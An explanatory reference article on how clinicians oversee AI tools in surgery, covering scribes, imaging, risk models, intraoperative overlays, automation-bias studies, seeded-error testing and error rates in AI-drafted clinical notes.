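# Clinician oversight of AI in surgery: documentation, imaging, decision support and intraoperative guidance

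## The AI tools used in surgery and what clinician oversight means

Artificial intelligence in surgery is software that does parts of surgical work that once needed a person's perception or judgement, such as writing notes, interpreting scans, estimating risk, recognising anatomy on video and, in some systems, moving an instrument. Most of it uses machine learning, in which developers fit a program to many past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use these tools before, during and after operations. The American College of Surgeons' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Surgery* lists risk analysis, clinical documentation, operating-room logistics, training and guidance during operations among the current uses.

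All of these tools make mistakes, and nearly every argument for their safety relies on a clinician noticing those mistakes. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, a news feature on the ethics of surgical AI, reports that surgeons must remain the final decision-makers, but this requirement does not establish whether they can make those decisions well. Clinician oversight, in the sense that matters for a patient, is a clinician's practical ability to judge an AI output and to accept, correct, reject or stop it before it affects that patient. This ability varies considerably between tools, even within a single routine operation.

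### One operation, five tools

A hypothetical woman with painful gallstones is due to have a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder by keyhole surgery. Working through small cuts with a camera and long instruments, the surgeon has to clip and divide the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The feared mistake is cutting the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct. Each AI tool used in her care has a real counterpart.

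In the clinic, an ambient scribe records a patient's conversation with the surgeon and drafts the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how the software captures sound, converts it into digital data, turns the data into text and then reshapes the text into a clinical document. An error can enter at any stage. The software might mistake one drug name for another, or drop the word "no" from "no chest pain" while summarising. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* evaluated a scribe at Singapore General Hospital that combines speech recognition with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and can transcribe five languages. The surgeon corrects and signs the note, and everyone who later treats the patient acts on it.

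Image-analysis software marks areas of a patient's scan and usually gives a probability that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, gives the example of a tool that highlights suspect regions in head scans and scores the probability of a bleed. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, decides what goes into the report. The surgeon plans from that report and may never learn what the software marked.

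A prediction model then uses her age, diagnoses and blood results to estimate her risk of a serious complication, say 12%. She and the surgeon use the estimate to decide whether to operate now, wait, or arrange closer care afterwards. Developers are also building predictors that use video. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review, lists one that predicts outcomes from a surgeon's movements during prostate operations and another that grades the difficulty of a gallbladder operation. A forecast is harder to check than a note. The surgeon can compare a note with what they remember of the conversation, but they have nothing similar to check the 12% against, and one patient's outcome will not prove the figure right or wrong.

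During the operation, software analyses the live camera picture and overlays colours, lines or labels on the surgeon's screen. It may shade the zones where cutting is safe or dangerous. It may also assess the critical view of safety, the anatomical view the surgeon should obtain before cutting the cystic duct and artery. The surgeon acts on the overlay within seconds. Software can already do both on video, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, though no controlled comparison has yet shown that it reduces bile duct injuries.

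After the operation, a program uses the video to draft the operative report, the surgeon's signed record of what was found and done. In *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery*, researchers tried this with two general-purpose models, since replaced by newer ones. For gallbladder operations, the drafts were least accurate on the clipping and cutting of the duct and artery, the step a later reader would most want reported correctly. Some tools document only one fact. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, studied a platform that automatically analyses gallbladder videos for the critical view of safety. Because ward staff, billing departments and researchers all rely on the signed report, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that software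 flag a missing fact and never infer one.

One tool's output can also become another's input. If the scribe omits the patient's blood thinner and the surgeon signs the note, a prediction model that draws on the record will calculate her bleeding risk without it. A surgeon looking only at the risk score may not notice the omission.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A signature or a person in the room does not meet that definition. The practical test in this reference for comparing surgical tools is whether the clinician has the information, time, competence and authority to overrule the tool. The test has no legal force. If any of these four conditions is missing, oversight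 is nominal, meaning it exists on paper but cannot change what happens.

Suppose the prediction model labels the woman with gallstones "high risk" and gives no reasons. Her record wrongly lists heart failure, and the model has counted it. Without seeing the model's inputs, the surgeon can believe the label or ignore it, but cannot correct it. An explanation from the tool may not solve this problem. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. The surgeon needs something to compare the output with, such as the patient's actual history.

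Surgeons also run short of time in routine work. For example, a surgeon may finish clinic with twenty-five draft notes to sign and ten minutes before the next operation. Each note takes minutes to check but only a few seconds to sign. Signed notes look the same whether or not the surgeon read them, so nobody who opens the record later can tell the difference.

Competence requires knowledge of both surgery and the tool. A surgeon who has performed thousands of gallbladder operations may still not know that the overlay's developers tested it mainly on cases with little inflammation. That surgeon may trust the overlay most when scarring hides the anatomy, which is when it is least reliable. The EDPS describes a similar gap in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers used a risk score for domestic violence and often lacked the training to interpret it.

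Staff can lose the authority to correct software even where the rules grant it. A radiologist might see that the software has wrongly put a patient's scan at the back of the queue, but work in a department where only a manager may reorder the list. Something similar happened in Poland's job centres between 2014 and 2019. According to the EDPS, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories and advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

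Real failures often involve several of the conditions at once. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors. The EDPS reports that many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

Other lists partly overlap with this one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is very close, with separate entries for explainability, time for review, expertise and authorisation. The EU's AI Act includes some of the same points. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), legislators have postponed the Act's high-risk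 duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires more than the four conditions do. It requires causal power, meaning that the person can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation. The four conditions cover both of these, but the paper also requires self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why intentions might matter. According to the EDPS, staff who reviewed its automated debt notices had the theoretical power and understanding to overrule them, but management rewarded volume and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

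In a hospital, much of that pressure would show up as too little time or too little real authority, so the four conditions would detect it. They would not detect a surgeon who has everything needed but does not bother to look. They also do not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. *The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026) summarises an experiment in which surgeons accepted about three in five wrong suggestions, and automation bias may help explain why. The conditions are best treated as a minimum. The clinician is not a working safeguard for a tool that fails any of them, and even when a tool passes all four, the number of errors clinicians catch still needs to be measured.

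### Approving, supervising and reviewing

Clinicians oversee these tools in three ways. They may approve each output before it takes effect, as when a surgeon signs a draft note. They may supervise a system while it runs and step in if something goes wrong. Or they may review a batch of outputs afterwards. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls real-time oversight "human-in-the-loop" when people are actively involved in the decisions and "human-on-the-loop" when the system operates more freely but people can still intervene. It uses "human-in-command" for people's ultimate authority over the system.

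Approval and supervision differ in practice when the clinician is distracted. A note that needs approval waits until the clinician signs it, but a supervised system keeps running, so a lapse of attention has the same effect as consent. Supervision can also leave less time for checking. A hospital can give surgeons longer to check their notes, but it cannot give them longer to assess an overlay while a patient is bleeding.

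The scribe, the prediction model and the report writer all suit oversight in which a clinician approves each output. The overlay is a mixed case. Its picture changes too quickly for anyone to approve each version, so the surgeon supervises the display but still decides on every cut. The same scan software can be overseen in different ways, depending on how it is used. A radiologist who writes the report approves the software's findings one by one, but Gaube and colleagues note that fully automated triage, in which software sorts the scans by urgency, could leave very little human involvement.

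Review afterwards can reveal problems that no single case would, such as drift, a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, equipment, practice or the software change. It cannot replace the other two modes, because it comes too late for the patient whose bile duct the surgeon has already cut. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of review systemic oversight and assign it to people who can retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing rules and contracts, in which a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining. The EDPS checklist suggests recording and analysing every override, auditing a fixed sample of decisions (its example is 10%), and planting simulated errors where they can harm nobody, to see whether the people on duty notice. Planted errors matter most, because a low override rate could mean either that the tool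 is good or that nobody is checking.

### Levels of robotic autonomy

Robots have an established autonomy scale. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that road vehicles already had defined levels of autonomy but medical robots had none, and they proposed six levels for medical robots.

| Level | What the human does | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Commands every movement | A remotely operated robot, including one that scales the surgeon's hand movements |
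| 1: Robot assistance | Keeps continuous control while the robot guides or assists | A surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where the instrument can go |
| 2: Task autonomy | Starts a specific task, monitors it and intervenes if needed | A robot that sews a line of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Selects or approves a strategy that the system has generated | A powered leg prosthesis that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement |
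| 4: High autonomy | Supervises while the robot makes medical decisions | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon |
| 5: Full autonomy | Nothing | A "robotic surgeon" that performs an entire operation |

The important change comes between Levels 1 and 2. Up to Level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. From Level 2, the surgeon controls it at discrete points, by starting, approving or stopping it, and oversight becomes supervision of a running system. Yang and colleagues considered the physician still in control "to a significant extent" up to Level 4.

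Most of the tools in the gallbladder case fall outside this scale, because the levels describe how much of the action a robot carries out by itself. These tools never touch the patient and affect them through the surgeon's decisions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, divides autonomy into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. An overlay monitors the operation and may generate an option ("cut here"), but the surgeon selects and executes. A scribe does even less, since it only produces text.

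Being off the scale does not mean a tool needs less oversight. A surgeon using a Level 0 robot controls every movement but can still cut the wrong duct because an overlay coloured it green. Even among robots, the level is an imperfect guide to danger. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

### The call for common standards

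In June 2026 Lenworth Jacobs, a professor of surgery at the University of Connecticut, called for common standards for AI in surgery in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, published in the *Bulletin* of the American College of Surgeons (Jacobs, 2026). The uses he names are clinical documentation, the analysis of images and data, decision support, consent discussions and help during operations. He compares surgery with aviation, which had many accidents in its early years and became one of the safest industries through standardisation, training, certification and global coordination. He argues that surgery is at a similar point and needs comparable standards, safeguards and lines of accountability. His model within medicine is the earlier work of the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, in setting objective criteria for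 care.

Some of the urgency rests on claims about robots that need qualifying. Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, but Lee and colleagues found nothing above Level 3 among the 49 robots in their review of US clearances up to 2023. The autonomous gallbladder removal listed in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* was performed on pig organs outside the body. The case for standards does not depend on either claim, since scribes and overlays already raise the problem.

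The aviation comparison is a good one, partly because aviation, despite strict certification and highly trained crews, has left pilots without the information and competence they needed for one automated function. Jacobs does not mention this. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that adjusted the tail automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down without warning. According to the EDPS, pilots had too little training on the software and too little information about what it was doing, and they struggled to override it in emergencies. Two fatal crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019. A general standard for "AI in surgery" could leave the same kind of gap unless it sets requirements for each tool. Surgery also varies more than aviation, since two inflamed gallbladders differ far more than two aircraft of the same model.

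Jacobs's article is a personal viewpoint and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily reflect the College's opinions. In its own, shorter statement, the College writes that AI "must function as a tool to augment surgical skills and decision-making", that it is not a replacement for clinical judgement, and that effective guardrails should be in place before a surgical practice adopts it. The statement does not specify what information a surgeon needs to exercise that judgement, or how much time the surgeon should have.

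## How often surgeons catch AI errors

The College leaves surgeons to judge AI output, and one experiment has measured how well they do this when the AI suggests where to cut. For a 2026 paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Filicori and colleagues added mock AI overlays suggesting an incision to 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Some of the overlays were wrong, and 19 surgeons decided which to accept.

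The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%), according to the summary by STITCHES, a newsletter for surgeons. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they rejected, was therefore 39.4%. They accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays, a false rejection rate of 23.1%. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were correct. These percentages fit 123 acceptances out of 160 correct overlays, which would make 231 judgements in all, compared with 380 if all 19 surgeons had judged all 20 frames once. The experiment's two phases may explain the difference.

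The experiment used still images, and it is unclear whether this made errors easier or harder to catch than in a real operation. During surgery, a surgeon can move the camera, pull the tissue aside and look again before cutting, but the surgeons in the experiment had no bleeding to control and no other patients waiting. The overlays were also mock-ups, and the catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the errors are. For example, a line drawn across the liver is easier to reject than one a few millimetres too close to the bile duct.

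The sample was also small. With 71 wrong overlays, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 29% to 51% if every judgement was independent. Each surgeon made several judgements, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 39.4% catch rate is not a reliable estimate for a commercial product, but even at 51%, surgeons would miss about half of the wrong overlays.

### What a surgeon's approval is worth

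About 31% of the overlays in the experiment were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool with that error rate. This example instead assumes that 5% of a tool's suggestions are wrong, an illustrative figure that does not describe any real tool. If surgeons accepted and rejected suggestions at the rates in the experiment, 1,000 suggestions would divide as follows.

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects | Total |
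|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 731 | 219 | 950 |
| Wrong suggestion | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 761 | 239 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 suggestions, the surgeons would let through 30 wrong ones and reject 219 right ones. Of all the suggestions, 5% would be wrong, compared with 4.0% of those the surgeons accepted. Their approval adds very little evidence that a suggestion is right, because they accepted right overlays only 1.27 times as often as wrong ones (76.9% divided by 60.6%). If they had accepted everything, that ratio would be 1 and their approval would provide no evidence.

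Rejections would also be a poor guide to the AI's errors, because only about 8% of the rejected suggestions would be wrong. The harm from rejecting good advice depends on what the surgeon does next. Spending another minute on careful dissection would do little harm, but cutting somewhere else could do a lot.

The calculation assumes that surgeons would be as alert at a 5% error rate as they were at 31%. That may be optimistic, since people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

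### Wrong advice in other specialties

Physicians outside surgery also follow wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers had marked some of the AI's predictions as potentially harmful, and about nine in ten of these were wrong. For the conditions those predictions concerned, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions.

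The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

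Some evidence also comes from surgeons reading text. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues had cardiac surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex surgical scenarios. The surgeons then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable. So the surgeons had been too generous at first, and they noticed some faults only once they had a good answer for comparison.

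An AI tool can raise physicians' average accuracy and still lead them into new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

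Much of this was due to the citations. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, a wrong answer with a convincing source is a realistic problem for any surgeon who uses a language model to look up guidelines.

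### Why clinicians accept wrong suggestions

Human factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. The surgeons who accepted wrong overlays made errors of commission. The experiment's acceptance figures do not cover errors of omission, which a surgeon could make by relaxing when the overlay marks no danger. Errors of omission do occur with older software that marks suspicious areas on scans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

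Limited attention is probably the most basic reason surgeons miss AI errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A surgeon watching the bleeding, the instruments and the clock has little attention left for an overlay that seems to be working. An overlay that is right 19 times out of 20 nearly always seems to be working, and checking it rarely turns up an error.

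*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology (the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples), found that participants relied more on AI estimates under time pressure. Reliance was lower among participants with more professional experience and higher among those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted decisions. This suggests that a clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked the AI's estimate enough.

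How a tool presents its output can also discourage checking. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. Presentation can also make clinicians more distrustful. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two AI systems that displayed their reasoning differently. Its measure of how often physicians distrusted a right answer was 4.6% for one system and 52.9% for the other. These figures rest on only 5 and 37 cases, and the systems differed in more than their displays.

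Surgeons may also accept a suggestion because it agrees with what they already believe. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that a surgeon may notice the outputs that support a first impression and play down the rest. It compares this with the bile duct injuries that Way and colleagues (2003) traced to mental shortcuts in how surgeons see the anatomy. *Surgery is Thinking* (Cahill, MacAonghusa and Duffourc, 2026) gives a similar account, in which surgeons constantly predict what the camera will show and can end up seeing what they expect. If a surgeon has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct and the overlay makes the same mistake, the surgeon will probably take the label as confirmation. But inflammation may have caused both errors, in which case the overlay's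 agreement isn't independent evidence.

Some AI outputs are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that automation bias increases when outputs are harder to confirm independently. Sometimes the reviewer lacks the knowledge to check them. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons working without AI correctly identified the surface of the gallbladder only 62% of the time. The trainees were five to six years out of medical school, and the study's two groups had done a median of 64 and 81 gallbladder operations. The AI helped these trainees, but they would be poorly placed to notice when it was wrong.

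*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried, so the problem is not entirely specific to AI. A surgeon who follows a wrong overlay might also have followed a wrong remark from a senior colleague, but a hospital can put the same overlay in every operating room.

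### Attempts to improve checking

Having AI tools explain their recommendations has had disappointing results. In earlier work by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's full reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers, though the study's very wide confidence intervals leave the size of the effect unclear. Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, a condition identified in *Trusting the Tool*. "High risk because of heart failure" meets that condition, since the surgeon can look for heart failure in the patient's history. A highlighted area on a scan mostly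 does not, because it shows where the software found something and the radiologist still has to work out whether anything is there.

Confidence displays have a similar weakness. In the respiratory failure experiment, the tool scored each condition from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar from "unlikely" to "likely", and clinicians still did worse when the tool was wrong. The experiment didn't test the tool without scores, so the scores may have helped a little. A score can only warn the clinician if it tends to show less certainty when the tool is wrong.

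Jabbour and colleagues also tested a stronger warning. For 134 of the clinicians, the tool withheld the predictions marked as harmful and displayed a message that it deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians, especially those who had never used AI in their practice, left more patients without a treatment they needed. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though each had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A tool in clinical use would not have these diagnoses, so it would be less reliable at hiding wrong predictions.

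Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. But it doesn't fully solve the problem. The dermatology physicians all committed to an answer first, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. They also kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the model was right, so committing first may make people more careful but also more reluctant to change a wrong answer.

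This order would be practical for much of surgery. A surgeon can write down an operative plan before opening the software's version, or point to where they intend to cut before an assistant turns on the overlay. It would not work for an overlay that stays on throughout the operation. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* used this order in an experiment on stomach operations. Surgeons watched a short video and drew the incision they thought best, then drew another after watching a version with AI labels. As the title reports, the AI improved their decisions.

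There is less evidence on training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which seems more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A surgeon who knows that an overlay fails when there is scarring knows when to look more closely. More surgical experience can help, but experienced clinicians may also ignore good advice or find the display a nuisance. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study using operation videos, surgeons with a certificate of advanced skill recognised an injury 70.4% of the time with an overlay and 84.6% without one. This difference was not statistically significant, and the study describes the idea that overlays distract experts as speculative. Surgeons without the certificate did better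 with the overlay.

### AI alone and AI with a clinician

If clinicians reject enough good advice, their review can make the final decisions less accurate than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which this happened. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

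The dermatology experiment shows a milder form of the same pattern. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the model was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. Physicians who could see its answers were right on 82.6%. Their own knowledge helped them avoid some of the model's errors, but they more often kept a wrong answer when the model's was right.

The Morais figures look even worse on this measure. In the example with 5% wrong suggestions, the surgeons would make the right decision on about 75% of all suggestions, while someone who accepted everything would be right on 95%. But that person would let through all 50 wrong suggestions, and the surgeons would let through 30. If catching the other 20 prevented 20 bile duct injuries, that benefit would far outweigh the 219 needless rejections. Accuracy alone cannot show whether clinician review is worthwhile, because it counts a mistake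 that causes a brief delay the same as one that severs a bile duct.

These experiments may underrate clinicians, who had to use an unfamiliar tool on written cases, and some evidence supports this view. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial with patient-care tasks, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who did not, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Reviews also find that clinicians do better on average with language models than without them, though the results vary widely and carry a substantial risk of bias. But physicians working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

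*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reported a sign of over-reliance in a more realistic task, in which an AI offered suggestions by voice while physicians were still questioning the patient. Surgeons who use a tool every day might learn where it fails, but only if they find out when it was wrong, and many wrong overlays will cause no visible harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeatedly accepting AI output can lead surgeons to confirm it passively instead of reasoning actively. Practice could plausibly improve average results, but none of these trials shows that it raises the catch rate.

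### Seeded-error tests

A hospital can also use the planted errors suggested in the EDPS checklist to measure how often its own surgeons catch AI errors. In this seeded-error test, the hospital uses recorded or simulated cases, mixes outputs known to be wrong with correct ones, and counts how many of the wrong ones the reviewer rejects.

The mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* is a good model for testing how often clinicians catch AI errors. The investigators changed 30% of an AI's ratings on 200 examinations by one category, which made them wrong but believable, and did not tell the six radiologists. Each radiologist read every examination without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas behind its rating. Sessions were at least a month apart so that the radiologists would forget the cases. The reading without AI helps separate mistakes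 the AI caused from those the radiologists would have made anyway.

The hospital needs more wrong outputs in the test to show a lower miss rate. A surgeon who misses 5% or more of wrong outputs has at most about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). So if a surgeon catches all 59, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the surgeon misses fewer than 5%. To show with the same confidence that a surgeon misses fewer than 1%, the hospital would need 299 wrong outputs and no misses.

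Even an excellent reviewer who misses only 1% of errors has about a 45% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 59. A hospital can allow one miss and still reach the same conclusion if it uses 93 wrong outputs. At the catch rate in the Morais experiment, a surgeon would have about a 1% chance of catching five errors in a row.

The calculation also requires the 59 errors to be independent. Fifty-nine versions of the same misplaced line would mostly test whether the surgeon can spot that one line. If ten surgeons split the 59 errors, the result describes the group and might hide one member who misses a lot. The test also needs plenty of correct outputs, since a surgeon who rejected everything would get a perfect catch rate. It should include cases where the tool fails to flag a danger, because surgeons can miss the danger without accepting a bad suggestion.

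The hardest choice is what share of the AI outputs should be wrong. At a realistic rate of 5%, a surgeon would have to review 1,180 outputs to see 59 wrong ones. At 30%, the surgeon would have to review only about 200. The rate was 30% in Dratsch's study and the later mammography study, and close to that in the Morais experiment. But surgeons who see an error in about every third case will soon start looking for them, and may then catch more of them than they would in ordinary work. A hospital could avoid this by planting a few errors at a time in the recorded cases that its surgeons already review for training, and adding up the results over a year.

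## Clinical notes and operative reports written by AI

Clinicians miss errors in AI-written notes and reports, even though these should be among the easier AI outputs to check, because a clinician approves each one and usually remembers what happened. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that doctors failed to catch certain AI errors before the summaries reached patients.

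Some AI-written documents are harder for surgeons to check than others. A clinic note records a conversation the surgeon has just had, but a chart summary condenses years of records the surgeon may never have read, and an operative report covers events that happened while the surgeon was concentrating on the operation.

### From conversation to signed note

An ambient scribe works from sound, so it misses anything that nobody says aloud. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, points out that they cannot capture body language or visible distress. Similarly, if a surgeon presses on a patient's abdomen during an examination and says nothing, the recording contains no finding. The draft may then omit the examination or include an invented one. The review lists notes describing examinations that never took place among the known failures.

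Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) sorts the errors at this step into deletions, substitutions, additions and speech credited to the wrong person. In surgery, a substituted word can be as serious as a dropped "no". For example, "left" in place of "right" records a hernia in the wrong groin. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report on findings by the patient body Healthwatch England, describes wrong drug names and diagnoses in British records.

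A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note. As *For the record* observes, this requires judgement about what is clinically relevant, while transcription only requires fidelity to what people said. A perfect transcript can therefore still lead to a wrong note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then settled on a wrist brace, and one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

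Models also invent content. Ontario's auditor general reported on 20 AI scribes in simulated consultations. Nine added details that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

Only the last two steps, editing and signing, belong to the clinician, who has to catch whatever went wrong in the first three.

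### Error rates and time saved

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis rate 356 AI drafts of notes from their own clinic visits. Omissions were the most common problem, in 18% of drafts. Invented information appeared in 11.5%, and 9.3% included something from the conversation that was inaccurate or credited to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. The physicians judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

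At that rate, a surgeon with 25 draft notes to sign after clinic would have one or two serious errors among them. The true rate in the pilot may have been higher, because the physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and a draft counted as correct if they missed its errors. The physicians were volunteers, and because the pilot ran in mid-2024, its figures may not describe current products.

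Published error rates can look much lower than these because some studies count errors per sentence instead of per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They found invented content in 1.47% of them, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one invention if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in bad notes, which would lower that chance.

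Comparisons of AI and human notes have had mixed results. *For the record* finds that reviewers often prefer AI notes and score them well for organisation and thoroughness. In a Veterans Health study covered by The Hospitalist, AI notes scored below human ones in every category. The gap was widest for a case of back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

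The main argument for AI scribes is that they reduce clinicians' paperwork, and the evidence for this is moderate. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual practice for two months. Physicians using Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could be chance. Both groups used the scribe in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted any effect. Both reported lower workload and less exhaustion. They noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

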